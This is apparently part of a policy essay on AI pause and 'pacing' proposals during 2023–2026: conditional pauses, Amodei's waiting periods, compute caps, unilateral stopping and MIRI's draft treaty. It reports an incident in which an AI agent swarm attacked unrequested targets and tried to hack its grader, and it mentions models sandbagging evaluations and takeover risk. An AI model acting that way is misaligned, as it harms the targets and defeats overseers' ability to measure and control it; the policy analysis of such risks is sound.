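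None of the three surveys asked about a halt, and people who think AI is moving too fast may simply want it to move more slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, suggests they do. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but the public wanted to slow development, not stop it. A month later, Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The two findings are compatible, because a person can want better medical software next year and still oppose building a machine that surpasses humans at everything.

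Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the defenders some encouragement. In it, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, the highest support for any of these policies. Such standards are much closer to a conditional pause than to a halt, but people can support them without imagining that they might stop development for years.

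Support for a halt might also fall once people heard the details. In 2023 a commenter on Karnofsky's essay thought the public might accept a pause on scaling but doubted it would accept one that covered hardware and lasted more than ten years, because of the job losses and stock market damage.

A fairer test would divide a large sample at random into two groups. One group would hear about a law that stops more capable AI until scientists agree it is safe, and the other about a law that stops a company only when its model fails a safety test. Both groups would hear the likely drawbacks. The existing evidence shows that a majority of Americans want slower development and stricter rules, but not that they prefer one kind of pause to the other.

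### How the participants read the record

By early 2025, Greenblatt thought Hubinger's plan looked worse than it had in 2023. In a review published with *RSPs are pauses done right*, he saw no likely way to get 80% of companies to adopt a reasonable policy if powerful AI arrived soon. Even if they did, he doubted that the United States would turn the policies into durable law. The EU's AI Act came closest, but he thought the EU had limited leverage over technology companies, which might ignore any unreasonable parts or leave the European market.

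Hubinger, who had presented scaling policies as the realistic alternative to a pause, wrote in 2026 that they were now "extremely unlikely" to become regulation. In his view, the old plan no longer really worked, so Anthropic had turned to a strategy based on transparency. His admission does not settle whether a halt would have done any better.

Karnofsky acknowledges that political will to slow AI as much as safety requires has fallen well short of what he hoped, and that some of the founding hopes for scaling policies now look untenable. But he thinks the lack of political will counts even more heavily against the movement for an immediate pause. If governments would not adopt mild conditional rules, he sees little reason to think they would have accepted a complete stop. He adds that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do, and that they care enormously about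 not slowing the industry down.

Habryka draws the opposite conclusion from the same years. In 2023 he favoured a slowdown that would have limited the computing power each company could use for training. He argues that governments have since shown less interest in conditional rules than in direct ones, and that a limit on computing power needs no elaborate system of tests. Karnofsky replied that he had seen no interest in limiting the size of training runs, only in making developers of large models report on them. California's law supports Karnofsky, because it covers developers according to how much computation they use for training but sets no maximum.

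Habryka never expected much political support for a pause in 2023, and thought that by 2026 support was about as strong as he had predicted, or slightly stronger. He did not think a short pause in those years would have been useful in itself, and would have supported one mainly because it would have made later pauses more likely. He would prefer to stop development at about the level of capability he expected in early 2027, which sounds rather like a threshold. He and Karnofsky disagree largely about what campaigners should have been asking for in the meantime.

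One supporter of scaling policies told Habryka that Habryka's view of them had aged better than the supporter's own, but still disputed significant parts of his argument.

None of the three is a neutral judge, since Hubinger and Karnofsky work for Anthropic, which benefits if people believe that stopping was never possible, and Habryka has argued against the company's approach for years. The bigger problem is that nobody tried the two strategies under equal conditions. Much of the field spent 2023 to 2025 on evaluations and conditional commitments, with help from the companies, while the campaign for a halt had far fewer allies in industry. That campaign's failure to win a law is therefore weak evidence that it could not have won one. The conditional strategy had more support and still did not produce a binding pause, which is stronger evidence about what that strategy can achieve.

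### Viable compared with what

Defenders of conditional pauses often compare a voluntary promise with a worldwide legal ban, which is harder to get. It would be fairer to compare conditional pauses with halts separately for company promises and for laws.

| | Conditional pause | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Promised by companies | Eight of twelve company policies had conditions for halting development in December 2025, and Anthropic dropped its general commitment two months later | No leading developer has promised one |
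| Required by law | The EU code leaves companies to judge the risk, and the two American laws enforce whatever a company has written | No government has imposed one |

Defenders of the conditional pause were right in 2023 about what companies would promise. Several developers accepted conditions that, on paper, would have required them to stop, and the same companies ignored the request for a six-month pause. The conditional pause has done only slightly better in law than an unconditional one. Governments have adopted the documents that companies wrote, but have not set thresholds of their own.

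Adding conditions does not always make a promise easier to obtain. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that persuading companies to agree to a conditional pause is "not strictly easier" than persuading them to pause. He has in mind pauses that depend on what rivals do. A company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about other companies' behaviour, which companies tend not to do. If it simply paused, it could define the pause to suit its own teams. Evidence about whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold can also be ambiguous. Anthropic spent months trying to decide whether a model could really help people build weapons.

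The record therefore supports a narrower claim than defenders first made. In 2023 a conditional promise was more viable than a halt, because companies were willing to make the promise but not to stop. Nothing since shows that it was the only viable route, and its leading advocate no longer expects it to lead to legislation. A halt still faces a hostile president and a public that prefers slowing down to stopping. But a conditional pause strict enough to satisfy the pessimists would face nearly the same opposition, because it too would eventually have to stop profitable companies from building their next model.

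## Slowing down without a capability threshold: the proposals of 2026

In the second half of 2026, people inside the leading AI companies began calling for an immediate slowdown, whether or not a model had crossed a danger threshold. Around the end of July, more than 1,000 of the companies' employees signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability arrives. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has since published some of the most detailed proposals.

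Pacing is easier to support than a halt because it lets progress continue. But in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits it may not bring. By December, three mechanisms were specific enough to evaluate: a wait before new models are allowed to help with AI research, a delay to a training run, and a cap on the computing power companies use to make AI more capable.

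### Amodei's two essays

Anthropic's chief executive joined the call in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would count as a catastrophe under Anthropic's 2023 definition.

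He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. But he believed that an extra year or two to study current models could greatly reduce the risk. This argument relies on a period when models are capable enough to be worth studying but not yet capable enough to cause a disaster. MIRI doubts that lessons from such a period would carry over to superintelligence.

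Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. Companies would host embedded evaluators, who could check any promise to slow down. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In November Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main provisions. The government could block a company from releasing a model commercially, or from training or using one internally, if doing so posed an unacceptable risk to the public. This would be a conditional pause imposed by the government, which neither California's law nor New York's provides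 for. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm.

The newer proposal, a speed limit, would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The wait would apply even if the new model passed every safety test, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human involvement or understanding.

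Anthropic took two smaller steps itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will adopt an experimental 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier". Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided the next generation needed better alignment and security than the company then had. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

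This pause comes closer than anything else Anthropic has done to what its first scaling policy promised, because the company held up training until its safeguards improved. No rule forced it to do so, and it had removed its general commitment to pause nine months earlier. But Anthropic chose the standard and the length of the delay, and other research continued. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another thought an insider would expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if they are allowed to examine Anthropic's training schedule.

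Amodei still rejects a halt because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes it can be built safely.

### How much time the waits would buy

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate what these measures would achieve. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used that group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI).

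| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

These delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped for. The first two columns show medians from wide ranges, and Lifland stresses the uncertainty. The estimates for the longer wait also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so it might achieve less. Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm Lifland's, because an error in the shared model would affect both.

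The wait causes so little delay because researchers keep using the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest. How much worse depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose, as a simplification, that the speed of research depends only on the model doing it, and that each new generation works faster. The table shows how fast research would go compared with no wait.

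| Time in which newer models double research speed | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 95% | 79% | 71% |
| 2 months | 85% | 50% | 35% |
| 1 month | 72% | 25% | 13% |

A fixed wait therefore does little while progress is moderate and much more if progress starts to run away. Amodei reasonably compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. By contrast, a scaling policy with a fixed testing interval provides less warning as progress gets faster.

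Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though he thinks the true effect is slightly larger. Researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the postponed run starts with better ones. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can lose customers by releasing a product late, even if its research loses almost no time. The delay may also do more good than the estimate implies, since its main purpose was to improve security and alignment before the new model existed.

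A law would have to define when the wait begins. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of a model. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would initially last 10 days and might rise to 90. An auditor could allow early use of a named version in an emergency, such as when a harmful model was already causing damage and the new version could counter it.

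Training could continue during the wait. annawang chose this because a ban on further training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing, and would let better algorithms accumulate and cause a sudden jump later. The rule would cover a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Evaluators would still have to measure capabilities, so a model that deliberately underperformed could avoid the wait. But evaluators would only have to compare two models, which is easier than deciding how much a model helps terrorists.

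### Capping the compute for capability research

A cap on computing power, or compute, avoids most of this testing. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also of the AI Futures Project, propose that companies take four steps:

1. They log every job that runs on their chips, with details such as who ran it and how long it took, and convert the time on different chips into one common unit.
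2. They classify each job by whether it helps make AI more capable, using both AI and human reviewers. Training, experiments on algorithms, and preparing training data all count.
3. They publish the share of compute that goes to each use, and an independent auditor checks the figures.
4. They reduce the share that goes to capability research and use the freed compute for customers and safety work.

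In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, which includes safety. After the change, capability research gets 19%, customers 51% and other research 11%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, so the company could earn more in the short term while its models improve more slowly.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add about a year before the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research. Amodei said a delay of roughly that length would make a large difference, but Larsen and Dean think it would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. They published the plan quickly because they considered it urgent, and they are not very confident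 in any of its details.

A cap on the share of compute also weakens as companies buy more chips. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 64 for capability research. A 15% cap reduces this to 15 units. If the company's total compute triples every year, the cap allows 45 units after one year, and after about 16 months the company could be using 64 units again. Another member of the group suggests a limit fixed at 10% of the compute that companies have at the end of 2026, which would stay at 10 units.

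Classifying the work may be harder than counting the chips. Larsen and Dean count any job that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that many cases are borderline. This broad definition prevents companies from relabeling capability research as safety work, but it also makes some alignment research compete with product development for the same 15%.

### Why the group prefers caps to thresholds

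Lifland reports that Amodei sees more promise in blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This would write the principle of a scaling policy into law. Anthropic's new waiting period therefore supplements the threshold approach.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, explains why the group disagrees. Under the approach Westover criticises, a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape control before deploying it. If they are not convinced, the company stops development until it has dealt with their concerns.

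Westover argues that even if a magic box could always show whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, blocking only the models that failed would be a poor way to control the pace of development. Thieves could steal algorithms from a company with weak security and might build a dangerous model even if the company never did. Stopping only at the edge of danger is also risky because the company may take longer to stop than it expected. Rivals and foreign governments would find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, but they can see what a company gives up by slowing down now. A pause that starts when a test fails could also surprise countries and come too late for them to negotiate.

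Real auditors have no magic box, and Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. This agrees with the earlier calculation of how much evidence such a case would need. Auditors would have to make contested judgements under heavy commercial pressure. Companies might then keep taking the same risks with official approval, and regulators could favour one company over another. Westover also acknowledges that strict auditors could stop American companies for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

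These objections are good reasons not to rely on safety cases alone, but a cap isn't enough on its own either. A company could stay within its 15% and still train a model that is too dangerous to run, only later than it would have without the cap. Someone would still have to judge that model. Lifland accepts this and supports giving governments the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks. The dispute with Amodei is instead about whether the slowdown should wait for evidence that a particular model is dangerous. Westover thinks recent incidents already show that development at full speed is unsafe.

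As a stopgap, Westover suggests a compute limit, a six-month wait before new models may do AI research, or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for that research. The longer-term goal is an international ban on developing more powerful AI until scientists know how to build it safely. Amodei also wants pacing, but in effect as a way to avoid the halt that the group wants it to lead to.

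### Stopping first or stopping together

A company that decides the AI race is too dangerous can stop alone or wait for others to agree to stop. In autumn 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander criticised stopping alone in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the idea that companies, employees and countries worried about AI must stop contributing to it even if others carry on. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

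Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause. He thinks it probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C, his name for everything else. Under Plan C, it helps if the leading companies and their employees take alignment seriously. If those companies close or those employees resign, Plan A becomes slightly more likely at best, and Plan C becomes much worse.

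Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) describes it as a plan in which the careful companies race ahead, pause together when AI is about to become dangerous, use their lead to make one system safe, and release it just before the others catch up. Buterin thinks this is much the same as the nationalist case for racing, since both assume that one's own side is good and must get there first. If every group acted on that belief, nobody would slow down. According to *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander answered that he had always preferred a pause that includes governments, and that a pause among the most alignment-minded companies was his second choice. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree.

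Irving argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the proposal. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too. It moves the affected staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If its rivals do not also stop, it resumes. The company loses some of its lead but does not permanently leave frontier development to less careful developers.

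A trial pause can be worthwhile even when rivals are too unlikely to follow to justify a permanent stop. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone by supposing that AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company leads and a 60% chance if somebody else does. If we assume, for illustration, a 90% chance if everyone pauses, stopping permanently improves the odds only if rivals are more than 67% likely to follow. In a trial pause, the company resumes with a smaller lead if nobody follows. If we assume its chance of success is then 78%, the trial is worthwhile if rivals are more than 17% likely to follow.

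Someone more pessimistic might put the chances at 5% if the careful company leads, 4% if a rival does, and 50% if everyone pauses. Even a permanent stop would then be worthwhile if the others were just over 2% likely to follow. Mowshowitz similarly lists the belief that alignment would almost certainly fail under Plan C as one of the assumptions that could justify stopping alone. Much of this argument is therefore the old disagreement about how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz is unsure about that, and agrees that Alexander's best point is that Plan A may fail, but he thinks reasonable calls to stop probably help in either case.

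A company that promises "we will stop if the others stop" doesn't have to do anything until its rivals act. This makes the promise look easier to obtain, but it also means that two companies can both make it sincerely and keep training while each waits for the other. To end the wait, they would have to agree on what counts as stopping and then judge the ambiguous evidence that Irving warns about. A company that pauses alone can do so immediately and later adjust its definition of the pause to match what others do.

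The limited evidence from 2026 favours Irving. Anthropic's policy contains a promise that depends on how safe its competitors are, and nobody has reported that this promise has delayed a model. The company's six-week delay to pretraining did not depend on anyone else, but it was short, and Anthropic did not present it as an attempt to make rivals stop.

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to try something similar to Irving's plan. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Critics usually object that China would catch up during the pause. Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese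 companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. China would then gain less ground during a pause, but it would still gain some, since it also does its own research.

### The antitrust suit

Companies that want to stop together also face a legal obstacle. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Earlier that month, Amodei had warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. He had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work need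 not wait for one.

The subscribers may well lose, because saying that an industry should slow down is not the same as agreeing to do it. But a signed promise to stop if a rival stops would be much better evidence for a future plaintiff. Companies are also unlikely to get a general antitrust exemption soon. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea for *AI & Antitrust*, published in November 2026, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

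The suit therefore strengthens the case for the other two routes. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement with a competitor, though it might still attract a complaint if it publicly invites others to follow. A law that slows every developer would not require any agreement among them.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Pessimists want governments to go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a draft agreement for a worldwide halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. The halt could last for decades, until certain conditions were met, such as a strong record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work.

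The draft has thresholds too, but they measure the computation that goes into a training run, counted in individual arithmetic operations.

| Computation in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² operations | No approval needed |

The limit is so low that nobody could repeat the training run of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and setting it too high could be fatal.

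The 2026 proposals reject waiting for a warning sign because the field has no reliable way to predict when a dangerous capability will appear. By the time somebody has trained a dangerous model, secret data centres may have spread, and governments will have to control the model's use as well as further training.

Governments could enforce the training limits by monitoring chips, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips from a supply chain that a few companies dominate. They would find existing chips through purchase records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would initially need physical access to check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones.

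If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. If training methods stayed the same, a small hidden cluster would therefore be a slow way to break the ban. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 would fit under the limit after about 15 months. A single invention can reduce the computation needed by more than a year of progress at that rate. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced it by an estimated factor of 7.2.

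For this reason the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. This is probably its weakest part, because a few researchers working on an algorithm in private are harder to find than a data centre, which needs a building and a large power supply. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Governments have restricted nuclear and chemical weapons research, but useful AI research is spread across far more companies and universities, and much of it has harmless uses.

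Scher and colleagues admit to other weaknesses. A government that openly abandoned the agreement would still have its chips, and might need little time to build something dangerous. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips. Members would begin with sanctions against a violator and could escalate to disrupting its AI development, which might cause a conflict. The monitoring could help an authoritarian government, though they think an unregulated race to superintelligence would concentrate power much more. The United States would also give up its lead.

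The largest obstacle is that no government with the power to start such an agreement wants to. The draft therefore includes a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures. The White House's recent agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November, could be a very early step of this kind, though it does not restrict development.

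Waiting for political support could make a halt harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues warned in November 2025 that limits on training would no longer be enough once AI could substantially automate its own development, because existing models could then find better algorithms. Governments would have to control how companies used those models, which would require more intrusive inspections. A year later, Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. An agreement written now would probably have to restrict the use of finished models for research, as Amodei's waiting period would do for a few months at a time.
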